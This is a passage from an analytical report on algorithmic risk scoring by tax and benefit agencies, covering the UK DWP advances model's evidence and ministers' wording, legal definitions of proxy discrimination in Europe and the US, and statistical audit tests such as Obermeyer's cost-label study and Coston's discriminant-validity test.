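DWP mainly measures the model's performance by comparing the share of flagged requests that caseworkers refuse with the share they refuse in a control sample. The share is 2.9 times as high among flagged requests, a figure usually rounded to three.

The sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each category, the ratio could not exceed 2, because half the sample would have the same refusal rate as the flagged requests. The ratio is 2.9, so DWP must have drawn the same percentage from each category or weighted the results afterwards. Either way, 2.9 would be a fair comparison with checking requests at random.

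Knowing that caseworkers would refuse flagged requests at 2.9 times the overall rate isn't enough to work out how often a flag is right. If they would refuse 5% of all requests, they would refuse 14.5% of the flagged ones, so more than 85% of flags would fall on legitimate requests. If they would refuse 20% of all requests, 58% of flags would be right. DWP does not give the actual overall rate in its fairness assessment or transparency record.

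The National Audit Office instead measured the money that DWP would otherwise have overpaid, and reported savings of £4.4 million over the three years to March 2025. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior official, also reports about 7,000 rejected requests in three years, worth less than £5.0 million. That is roughly 2,300 rejections a year. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, so about one in 400 ends in a rejection that DWP credits to the model.

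DWP told the National Audit Office that it can't separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analytics. As a result, nobody outside the department can tell whether the model saves enough to cover its cost.

In its fairness assessment, DWP also credits the model with having "contributed to more than halving the estimated scale of the problem". DWP estimated fraud on advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22, and fraud and error at £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. The midpoint fell by about £22 million, but the model directly saved at most £1.7 million a year. The size of the fall is also uncertain because the ranges overlap so much. Schofield says DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud on advances and infers it from wider statistics. He credits most of the prevention to the department's controls as a whole. The model may deter some fraudsters from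 applying, but that effect can't be separated from the effect of the other controls using these figures.

DWP promised a separate assessment of the model's effectiveness. On 10 July 2026, it wrote about that assessment to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending. The committee published the letter on 3 September as DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

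### The critics and the department's replies

The committee had been pressing DWP for years. In an early report, it drew on evidence from the Public Law Project and concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP admitted that its pilot "did not work very well at first" and promised to test new models on small groups before wider use. Tech Monitor reported a similar exchange, in which officials accepted that the system was biased but said it was still at an early stage.

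The Stack reported that in January 2025 the committee asked to see the latest fairness results, "in confidence if necessary". DWP briefed the committee privately that June and published the assessment in July.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the model is proportionate. This is probably the most serious criticism, because DWP justified the model partly by the scale of fraud and the model's effectiveness. A department spokesperson replied that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call", but neither point addresses the small savings.

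Selman also criticises the transparency record, in which DWP withheld 17 fields, including almost everything about the training data. DWP says the missing details could help fraudsters. That is plausible for some inputs and thresholds, but less so for the quantity of data or how DWP stores it. Selman points out that people cannot appeal against gaps in a transparency record, as they can against a refused freedom of information request. Amnesty International objects to the missing equality data, and told the committee that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

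### What "directly" leaves out

DWP has often described the model in terms that make it sound less like a fraud detector. In 2023 a minister described the department's analytics as a way to find claims that "may warrant closer inspection" (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2023). Two years later another minister, Andrew Western, told an MP that DWP does not use the term "algorithmic fraud detection tool", and in the same answer called the model an effective "fraud prevention control" (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025).

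In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had been upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and stated that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

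The reply is defensible if "fraud investigation" means the work of DWP's counter-fraud teams, because the advances model sends requests to ordinary caseworkers. But Spencer had asked about "investigation", and the reply narrowed the question by adding "fraud" and "directly". Most readers would conclude that machine learning plays no part in deciding whom DWP suspects of fraud. The department had already published the number of rejections credited to the model and the model's results by age, which would have answered part of the question.

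The same reply listed Targeted Case Reviews among DWP's measures against fraud. In these, staff or contractors check an existing Universal Credit claim. The claimant has two weeks to send evidence or risk having payments suspended, and then answers questions by phone. DWP may select a claim because it suspects an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. In December 2024 Western had told Parliament that "algorithm driven risk scoring is not used" to choose the cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). At the time of the National Audit Office's report, DWP chose cases by simple rules or at random.

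*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that by November 2026 DWP was testing an AI model to help select claims for these reviews, with staff making all the decisions. Readers can tell from that description that AI can affect whose claim gets checked. Western's 2024 answer may have been true at the time, but it no longer describes the whole process.

The October and November statements are consistent only if a review is separate from a fraud investigation. But the National Audit Office found that reviewers who suspect fraud pass the claim to the counter-fraud team. A claimant selected for review by a model could therefore end up being investigated, even though the model never referred the claim "directly". The October wording is literally compatible with the test but would mislead someone who wanted to know whether AI affects who is investigated.

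How DWP judges the test will depend on its measure of success. Its main measure for the reviews is money saved, which includes past overpayments found and an estimate of future ones prevented. By March 2025 the reviews had saved an estimated £581 million and cost about £358 million. DWP also tracks the share of reviewed claims that turn out to be wrong. This was 20% in 2024–25, compared with 24% in the random sample DWP used for its fraud and error statistics. DWP explains that the random sample counts any error above 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones. A model trained to predict any error could raise the share of wrong claims found without saving more money, much as the most accurate classifier in the American audit simulations found the least unpaid tax.

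## When a system can be said to select on a protected trait

The UK model for benefit advances flags non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, although nationality is apparently not an input. One could say that the model selects on nationality, that it uses proxies for nationality, or only that it flags non-UK nationals more often. Each claim needs different evidence. Researchers and lawyers discuss the first two as **proxy discrimination**, but they don't agree on what it is.

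### A model that never sees the trait

A hypothetical agency has 1,000 files, half of them from people with a protected trait, T. One postcode is home to 80% of the people with T and 20% of the others. Past checks of all 1,000 files recorded an error in 20% of the files of people with T and 10% of the other files. Both rates were the same inside and outside that postcode.

| | People | Recorded errors |
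|---|---|---|
| With T, in the postcode | 400 | 80 |
| With T, elsewhere | 100 | 20 |
| Without T, in the postcode | 100 | 10 |
| Without T, elsewhere | 400 | 40 |

A model that has the postcode but not T learns an error rate of 18% for the postcode (90 errors in 500 files) and 12% elsewhere (60 in 500). If the agency can check 500 similar files and starts with the highest scores, it checks everyone in the postcode. People with T are then four times as likely as others to be checked (80% against 20%), although they are only twice as likely to have an error. Among people whose files are correct, those with T are also four times as likely to be checked.

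This ratio results largely from the selection rule. If the agency instead held a lottery in which each person's chance was proportional to their score, it would check 56% of people with T and 44% of those without it.

Deleting T also replaces some people on the list with others who are less likely to have errors. With T as an input, the agency would check the 500 people who have it and find 100 errors. If T is deleted, the agency skips 100 of them, who live outside the postcode, and checks 100 people in the postcode who don't have T. It finds 90 errors. The 100 people added have an error rate of only 10%, and they are on the list because they live near people with T.

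A model with no proxies might still select unevenly. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) that if the target variable is associated with a trait, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association. A perfectly accurate model would pick only the 150 files with errors, but would still pick people with T twice as often as others.

### Competing definitions

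In its original American use, the term "proxy discrimination" meant intentional discrimination. In redlining, for example, businesses denied services to neighbourhoods they considered risky because of who lived there. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe how a company could use an algorithm to hide such a motive, which they call masking. The company might find that 90% of people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin, then reject that group. Under the original definition, the invented agency discriminates only if someone chose the postcode because of the people who live there. The public record doesn't show anyone at the IRS, DUO or Cnaf choosing an input for such a reason.

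The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz (2020) also include unintentional cases. They call a neutral input a discriminatory proxy if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it correlates with the trait. Suppose an insurer finds that membership of a support group for Huntington's disease predicts high medical costs. Membership is useful only because it reveals who carries the gene. Now suppose education affects both religious belief and the vocabulary people use in application letters. A hiring model that uses vocabulary to predict qualifications could then disadvantage religious applicants. Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination, because the vocabulary is informative about education whatever the applicant's religion.

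The postcode is a discriminatory proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, because it predicts errors only by revealing who is likely to have T. But suppose a local office gave everyone in the postcode bad advice, so that people there had an error rate of 18%, compared with 12% elsewhere, whether or not they had T. The model and its list of 500 people would be the same, and the agency would still check people with T four times as often, but the postcode would no longer fit the definition. Telling the two situations apart therefore requires records of who has T.

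The computer scientist Anupam Datta and colleagues (2017) proposed a definition of proxy use that doesn't depend on why the input is useful. The input, or something the model computes from several inputs, must be closely associated with the trait, and it must influence the output, meaning that changing it alone can change the output. The association must run both ways. If a gym has separate locker rooms for men and women, a person's locker number is enough to determine their sex, but their sex isn't enough to determine the number. The proxy is therefore the locker room, which a model can work out from the number.

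Both versions of the postcode story meet these conditions to a degree. The conditions are useful because an auditor can check them without a theory of what causes errors, but the definition also covers cases that hardly anyone would call discrimination. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of a model that uses the locker room to predict which exit a gym member will leave by.

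Tschantz compares these and other definitions by breaking them into parts. **Proxy capacity** is how well an input could reveal the trait. **Proxy use** is whether the input actually affects the output. A photograph of a face has a high capacity to reveal skin colour, but a model that takes photographs as input doesn't necessarily use that capacity. The case for calling something proxy discrimination is stronger if the trait itself is not an input, outcomes differ by trait, and the proxy either causes that difference or is in the model because of its capacity.

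Tschantz doubts that any combination of these parts can serve as the single definition. Capacity is a matter of degree and depends on the population. An input could be unrelated to race across Georgia but strongly related to it in Atlanta. Nearly every input has a little capacity, and many training methods use every input to some extent. A precise definition would therefore either be artificially narrow or "disallow almost all classification".

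This is a good reason not to ban proxies as such, but an auditor can still test the narrower claim that a system selects on T. The auditor retrains the model with T as an additional input and checks whether the suspected proxy's weight falls.

| | Errors depend on T | Errors depend on the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on people with T, relative to others | 4 times | 4 times |
| Discriminatory proxy for Prince and Schwarcz | Yes | No |
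| Proxy use for Datta and colleagues | To a degree | To a degree |
| Weight of the postcode without T | 6 points | 6 points |
| Weight of the postcode with T added | 0 points | 6 points |

If errors depend on T, the system can fairly be said to select on T by way of the postcode. If they depend on the postcode instead, the system selects on the postcode, and people with T bear most of the burden. The test is less reliable when two inputs contain almost the same information. As Tschantz explains, some training methods then split the weight between them, so each can look like a proxy for the other. Someone who knows the field has to decide which one matters.

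### What statistical remedies do

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) summarises several methods for removing a proxy's effect. In Pope and Sydnor's (2011) method, analysts include the protected trait as an input when they train the model, so that the other inputs don't pick up its effect. They then set the trait's weight to zero before scoring anyone.

In the original postcode example, the trained model gives T a weight of 10 points and the postcode none. Once the analysts remove the weight of T, everyone has the same score, so the agency can only choose at random. Its 500 checks then find about 75 errors instead of 90. In the bad-advice version, the postcode keeps its 6 points, and the agency still checks people with T four times as often. The remedy removes only the part of the disparity that comes from the proxy standing in for T. An agency that wants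 equal rates of checking would have to impose them separately.

Yang and Dobbie (2020) propose splitting each input's effect into a part that is correlated with the trait and a part that is not, then removing the correlated part. They also suggest estimating the weights only from a group that officials are assumed to have treated fairly, and applying those weights to everyone. In the original example, this second method would also give the postcode no weight, because the error rate among people without T is 10% both inside and outside it.

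Real models may have dozens of inputs that correlate with the trait and with each other. Fagan cites Gillis, who found these effects hard to separate reliably, and Altenburger and Ho, who showed that Pope and Sydnor's method often depends on the trait being independent of the other inputs, which it isn't when some of them are strong proxies for it.

These methods can't fix bad labels either. If the officials responsible for the postcode were simply stricter than their colleagues, they would record more errors there, and the data would look the same as in the bad-advice version. The methods would then leave the effect of the officials' strictness in the scores.

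### The dispute over training with the trait

These remedies all use the trait in training, although the finished model scores people without it. American scholars disagree about whether using it in training is discrimination. In Fagan's summary, Pauline Kim argues that some ways of removing bias don't discriminate and so need no special justification, while Jason Bent argues that they need the same justification as affirmative action. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang say that such methods necessarily take race into account, and Sandra Mayson warns that including race in a model may count as intentional discrimination.

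In the postcode example, after the remedy, nobody's score depends on whether they have T. But the agency used data on T to choose the weights, and those weights raised the chance of a check from zero to 50% for each of the 400 people without T who live elsewhere. A defender of the remedy would say that these people had escaped checks only because the old model used the postcode as a sign of T. A critic would say that the agency raised their risk for the sake of people with T.

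The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based university admissions, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, made this dispute more urgent in the United States. The Court quoted an older ruling that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". That principle counts against using proxies either to exclude a racial group or to help one. Neither the ruling nor the scholars Fagan cites settle whether a tax or benefit agency may use race if its only purpose is to remove race's influence from a model.

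Many agencies don't have the necessary data. The IRS doesn't ask for race, and too few of the people the UK model flags answer the equality questionnaire.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law distinguishes between **direct discrimination**, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and **indirect discrimination**, in which a neutral rule puts people with the trait at a particular disadvantage. An operator can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination generally has no such defence, even if the trait helps predict the outcome. In *Test-Achats*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, although sex helps predict claims.

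Weerts and colleagues argue that using some proxies for a protected trait is direct discrimination, which requires no intent under European law. Most writers on algorithms treat proxies as indirect discrimination, but the courts already find direct discrimination when a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected trait. For example, rejecting a job applicant because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination.

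British courts treat a criterion as directly discriminatory only if everyone it disadvantages has the protected trait, although it need not disadvantage everyone with that trait. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay, while women of the same age swam free. The rule disadvantaged only men, so it discriminated directly by sex.

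The EU's Court of Justice has been less strict. In *WABE*, it held that a workplace ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct religious discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be. The second rule could also affect a non-religious person who wears a large political badge, but some religions require large signs such as a head covering.

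Weerts and colleagues suggest that a claimant against an algorithm would need to show that a criterion in the model is inextricably linked to the trait and that it significantly influenced the unfavourable result. To establish the link, she would have to argue that the criterion would not have applied to her if she did not have the trait. A correlation wouldn't be enough. The invented postcode fails this first test, because a fifth of the people it disadvantages don't have T.

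A combination of inputs may be more closely linked to a protected trait than any one of them is. Suppose a boys' school began admitting girls 20 years ago. Knowing only that someone attended the school, or only that they are over 50, is little help in inferring their sex, but a former pupil over 50 is a man. The Dutch childcare model used both a person's age and the age of their citizen service number, and a 40-year-old with a two-year-old number has almost certainly arrived recently. Even so, using both inputs might not prove direct discrimination by ethnicity. In *Jyske Finans*, the Court of Justice held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

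Weerts and colleagues also show why auditors should check individual categories as well as the overall correlation. In American census data on about 49,000 people, they measured how strongly a person's listed relationship to the householder was associated with sex, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (interchangeable). The result was only 0.271. But almost everyone listed as "husband" was male and almost everyone listed as "wife" was female, so those two categories are nearly perfect proxies for sex.

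If French judges applied the British test in the case against Cnaf, the minimum income benefit known as RSA would be one of the challengers' stronger examples. Only people with low incomes can receive RSA, so an input that raises recipients' scores disadvantages only people in economic difficulty, which is a protected trait in France. The challengers also make the broader claim that any input tied to a protected trait is direct discrimination if it raises the score. This goes well beyond what Weerts and colleagues propose.

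### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

The American counterparts are **disparate treatment** and **disparate impact**, but disparate treatment is narrower than direct discrimination. It requires either intent to discriminate or explicit use of the trait. Most scholars therefore assume that leaving the trait out of a model is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone chose the other inputs to harm a group.

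Even a very strong correlation may not prove intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for military veterans in Massachusetts, at least 98% of whom were men, because its purpose was not to exclude women. But courts can presume intent when a criterion makes little sense except as a way of reaching a group. The Court has written, for example, that a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews.

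A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate. In employment cases, the claimant first shows that a practice produces substantially unequal results. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves the same purpose with less unequal results.

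Predictive models fit poorly into this scheme. A model uses inputs that correlate with what the employer wants to predict, so the employer can nearly always call the model job-related. Tschantz cites several scholars who conclude that most models would pass, but James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich argue that an employer should have to show that a model's scores explain job performance, not just correlate with it. The postcode would fail that test in the original example but might pass if bad local advice caused the errors.

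### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025 the Trump administration has largely abandoned disparate impact in federal enforcement. An executive order of 23 April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing the disparate impact provisions of laws and regulations, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*. That December the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money.

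National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) explains that the December rule covers state and local agencies that receive federal money. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful. The rule matters more for state benefit offices than for the IRS, which is itself a federal agency. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) adopted a similar rule in June 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed in July. The health department's version, described in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), probably affects benefits most, because that department funds state programs such as Medicaid.

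The Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* explains that an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal results and offer an equally effective alternative. The EEOC has since begun to withdraw its guidance, starting with two documents nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

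The Justice Department's opinion doesn't change the employment statute or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). People who deal with a benefit office are in a weaker position than job applicants because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. They depended on federal agencies to act for them.

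The administration's main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. The argument has some merit, because an employer that fears a lawsuit could adjust its hiring until the numbers seem acceptable. But an agency can also reduce a disparity by changing the target or dropping an input, without treating anyone differently because of race.

Federal enforcement still covers proxies that someone uses on purpose. The law firm Pillsbury quotes guidance from July 2025 under which neutral criteria are unlawful if an organisation adopts them "with the intent to advantage or disadvantage individuals based on protected characteristics". The postcode model would escape this rule unless someone chose the postcode with that intent. An agency might now prefer not to measure its racial gaps, because continuing to use a model after learning what its proxies do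 could look intentional. Grimmelmann and Westreich had warned that a legal test based on what employers know would discourage them from examining their models.

### Fagan's test of weakest proxy power

Fagan proposes comparing models instead of trying to decide whether a particular input is a forbidden proxy. If two models achieve the same lawful goal equally well, the operator should use the one with less **total proxy power**. To estimate it, an analyst multiplies the strength of each input's correlation with the protected trait by the input's importance in explaining the outcome, then adds up the results. Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models. One uses credit scores and has a total proxy power of 0.08 for race. The other uses data such as the customer's device type and email address, and the lender should choose it because its total proxy power is only 0.05.

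Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on proxy power for cases where the model with less proxy power is slightly less accurate. A ban would make sense only for inputs that are perfect or near-perfect substitutes for the trait and don't help the operator achieve its goal. Claimants would have to find the better model, provided they get the data to test it.

Elzayn and colleagues dropped six inputs from their model of overclaimed tax credits and narrowed its racial gap with little loss of performance, which is close to what such a claimant would need to show. Someone challenging the UK advances model couldn't try removing inputs, because they are secret.

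Fagan also suggests a simpler measure, which is how much more of the variation in outcomes the model explains when race is added. A small increase is supposed to indicate low proxy power. This can give the wrong answer, because race also adds little to a model that already contains good proxies for it. In the postcode example, adding T to a model with no inputs raises the explained share of the variation in errors by about 2 percentage points, but adding it to the postcode model raises the share by only 1.3. By this measure, the model that uses the proxy has less proxy power than the model with no inputs. Multiplying correlation by importance ranks the two models correctly here. Fagan cautions that the simpler measure is not suitable in every context.

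A more basic limit is that Fagan takes the operator's goal as given. In American tax audits, targeting total unpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits reversed the racial gap among people claiming the same credit. A test that compares only models with the same goal would not detect the effect of that choice.

### Traits that no law protects

People also object to selection on traits that the law doesn't cover. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe Dutch car insurers that charged more if a customer's apartment number included a letter, as in 4A or 20C. No law protects people with such addresses, but a customer who learns of the practice would reasonably ask what the letter has to do with driving. The practice may also reinforce inequality if, for instance, these apartments are mostly in divided houses where poorer people live.

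How much protection people have depends partly on whether the law's list of protected traits is closed. The EU's equality directives have closed lists, while the European Convention on Human Rights ends its list with "other status", which lets judges add to it. A closed list is easier to follow but may leave out groups that an algorithm creates. With an open list, an agency may not know in advance which distinctions it will have to justify.

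Legal protection for people with low incomes varies by country. France prohibits discrimination against people in economic difficulty, but American law has no general rule against it. American lenders can't discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance, but that rule doesn't apply to tax audits. A Black taxpayer and a poor white taxpayer could therefore both face more audits because of the same input, and only the Black taxpayer would have a trait that American discrimination law recognises.

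The statistical tests work for any trait that someone has recorded. Morris and colleagues, for example, retrained models to examine whether the credit-based scores used by American car insurers are a proxy for income. Tax and benefit agencies could run such a test more easily for income than for race, because they usually have income on file. Cnaf's rule is to keep a sensitive input only if benefit law explains its link to errors. That rule could extend to traits that no law protects, and it would exclude an apartment letter but not low income.

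## Tests that reveal the effective objective

Auditors can investigate a system's effective objective even if the operator keeps its model secret, describes it loosely or misunderstands it. Six kinds of test are useful, and they differ mainly in the data they need. Auditors usually have to combine several.

### Hold the score fixed and compare outcomes

If a score measures need, people with the same score should be about equally needy, whatever group they belong to. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) applies this test to a score that American health systems use to choose patients for care management programs. These programs give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments.

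The team obtained scores, insurance claims and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and did not include race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

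For a score R and an outcome Y, the test compares E[Y | R, Black] with E[Y | R, White]. The team ran it using both illness and cost as outcomes.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Annual cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Annual cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Black and White patients with the same score had nearly the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker. This happened because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poverty, distance from a clinic, distrust of doctors and discrimination can still keep people from getting care.

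The team then trained three new models that differed only in their label.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The study's best-known result is a larincrease from a simulation of removing the bias, which raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. It used illnesses that no model could have known about in advance, so it measures the size of the problem, not what a better model would achieve.

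The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. In an experiment, a new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to build on this experiment in a later version of the product.

Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, however, that Optum, the manufacturer, publicly called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use information other than cost to select patients. The researchers offered other organizations free help with removing bias, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. In 2020 the consulting firm Milliman ran a similar test on its own risk scores, comparing the later chronic conditions of Black patients with those of other patients who had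 similar scores.

A benefit agency would find this test harder to run. Hospitals record costs and diagnoses for all their patients, but an agency knows outcomes only for the cases it checks, so it would need a random audit sample. The figures Britain's DWP published for its model of benefit advances can't replace that sample, because they pool everyone above the cutoff. If one group's scores cluster just above the cutoff, a smaller share of its flags will be correct, even if each score means the same thing for every group.

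The test also can't identify the label by itself. A model that predicted the number of insurance claims might give similar results to one that predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues could be sure because they knew which label the manufacturer had used.

### Simulate rival objectives

An auditor with a random audit sample can rank the same files by each of several candidate objectives, select as many files as the agency does, and see which list most resembles the agency's own. The study of race and US tax audits used this test to show that the IRS was looking for overclaimed credits.

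Obermeyer and colleagues made a similar comparison using the 1.3% of observations in which patients were enrolled in the program. This comparison helps assess Optum's objection because enrollment depended on doctors and eligibility rules as well as the score.

| Enrollment rule | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
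| Random choice among similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The patients who enrolled had almost the same racial makeup as a random selection of patients with similar scores. At this hospital, the other information that Optum mentioned did little to correct the score.

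The costs don't match as well. The patients who enrolled accounted for 2.9% of all costs, compared with 4.4% under random choice, so something favored patients with lower costs among those with similar scores. This may be because nursing home residents were not eligible. A comparison by race alone would have missed the cost difference. Auditors should therefore compare several features of the lists and, if they have individual records, closely examine those on which the candidates disagree.

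A simulation can only compare objectives the auditor thought of. The correct objective can also be rejected if the auditor's model of it predicts badly.

### Check what else the score predicts

A score can predict the intended outcome fairly well and still predict something else better. In the social sciences, a measure has **discriminant validity** if it doesn't capture things it isn't supposed to measure. A depression questionnaire that mainly detects anxiety would lack it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test for yes-or-no outcomes.

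The auditor needs the scores and outcomes of a group of people. At least one outcome must be a permissible target, such as good grades for a law school applicant, and another an impermissible one, such as race. The test has three steps:

1. Use some of the people to convert the score into a probability of each outcome. This is a separate calculation for each outcome.
2. For everyone else, calculate the loss (the prediction error) for each outcome.
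3. Subtract each person's loss on the permissible outcome from their loss on the impermissible one. Call the difference Δ.

The null hypothesis is E[Δ] ≤ 0, meaning that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one. The test statistic is

W = Σ sign(Δᵢ) × rank(|Δᵢ|),

which is large if most of the differences, and especially the big ones, are positive. A large enough W rejects the null hypothesis, and the score passes.

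If there are several permissible outcomes, the auditor instead ranks the losses within each person, from 1 for the best-predicted outcome, and averages the impermissible outcome's rank across people. With three permissible outcomes and one impermissible one, the average should be 2.5 if the score predicts all four equally well. A significantly higher average is a pass. Failing either version of the test is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

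Coston tried the test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students, but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A version trained to hide race from a second model also failed.

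The other example was COMPAS, a score used in American courts to predict reoffending. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years. COMPAS clearly failed the test on whether a defendant was under 25, and narrowly failed the test on race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because even a useless score gets a low loss on an outcome that is nearly the same for everyone. In the law school data, 93% of students are white. Step 1 would turn a useless score into a 93% probability of being white for every student, with an average log loss (the loss used here) of about 0.25. About half the students get above-median grades, so a useless score's loss on that outcome is about 0.69. The score would therefore seem to predict race much better than grades. Coston includes step 1 to keep such differences in base rates from distorting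 the comparison, but it doesn't prevent the distortion here.

The evidence against the original law school model is better. It scored 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades on an accuracy measure that doesn't depend on base rates and where guessing scores 0.5. The second version's failure is harder to interpret because its correlation with race was only 0.10, down from 0.39.

In a benefit agency, the same problem could let a bad score pass. Suppose 10% of files contain an error and half the claimants have a protected trait. A useless score would have a loss of about 0.33 for errors and 0.69 for the trait, so it would pass easily. An auditor could avoid this by measuring how much the score improves on a useless one for each outcome.

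### Work out the weights behind a ranking

A welfare program may put a group first because its members would benefit more or because its designers care more about them. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) develops a way to separate the two explanations and applies it to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began paying cash to poor families in 1997. Officials ranked households by a poverty score, and indigenous households tended to rank higher than similar non-indigenous households.

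The evaluation covered 506 villages, of which a random 320 joined the program first. By comparing them with the rest, the researchers could estimate how much different kinds of household gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance. They then looked for the weights that best reproduced the official ranking. The value of enrolling household i is

w(xᵢ) × (α + Σⱼ βⱼΔvᵢⱼ),

where Δvᵢⱼ is the household's expected gain in outcome j, βⱼ is the weight on that outcome, and α is the value of enrolling a household whatever it gains. The welfare weight w(xᵢ) depends on characteristics such as income, household size and indigenous status.

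Indigenous households gained enough more from the program to explain their higher rank. Their implied welfare weight was about 17% lower than that of other households, but that figure depends on details such as how consumption was measured, and in one alternative version the weight was slightly positive. It is safer to conclude that most of their priority reflects larger gains. The estimates also attribute less than 1% of the program's implied value to health and schooling, although policy documents emphasized both.

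The method only works if some characteristics affect a household's gains but not its welfare weight. Otherwise one could set every β to zero and explain the whole ranking by w. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that officials cared about details such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household only because they affect the gains. If officials also cared about them for other reasons, the estimated weights would be wrong.

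The weights are also weak evidence of what officials intended. Officials designed the poverty score to approximate whether a household's income made it poor, which did not require anyone to decide how much weight indigenous households should get. When the government revised the formula in 2003 to favor older and smaller households, the implied weight on indigenous households became slightly positive.

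A tax agency could adapt the method by replacing the household's gain with the money an audit would recover and the burden it would impose. If the agency audited one group more than another even though the money recovered and the burden were the same for both groups, it would be acting as if audits of the first group were worth more. Estimating these amounts would again require random audits.

### Change the inputs

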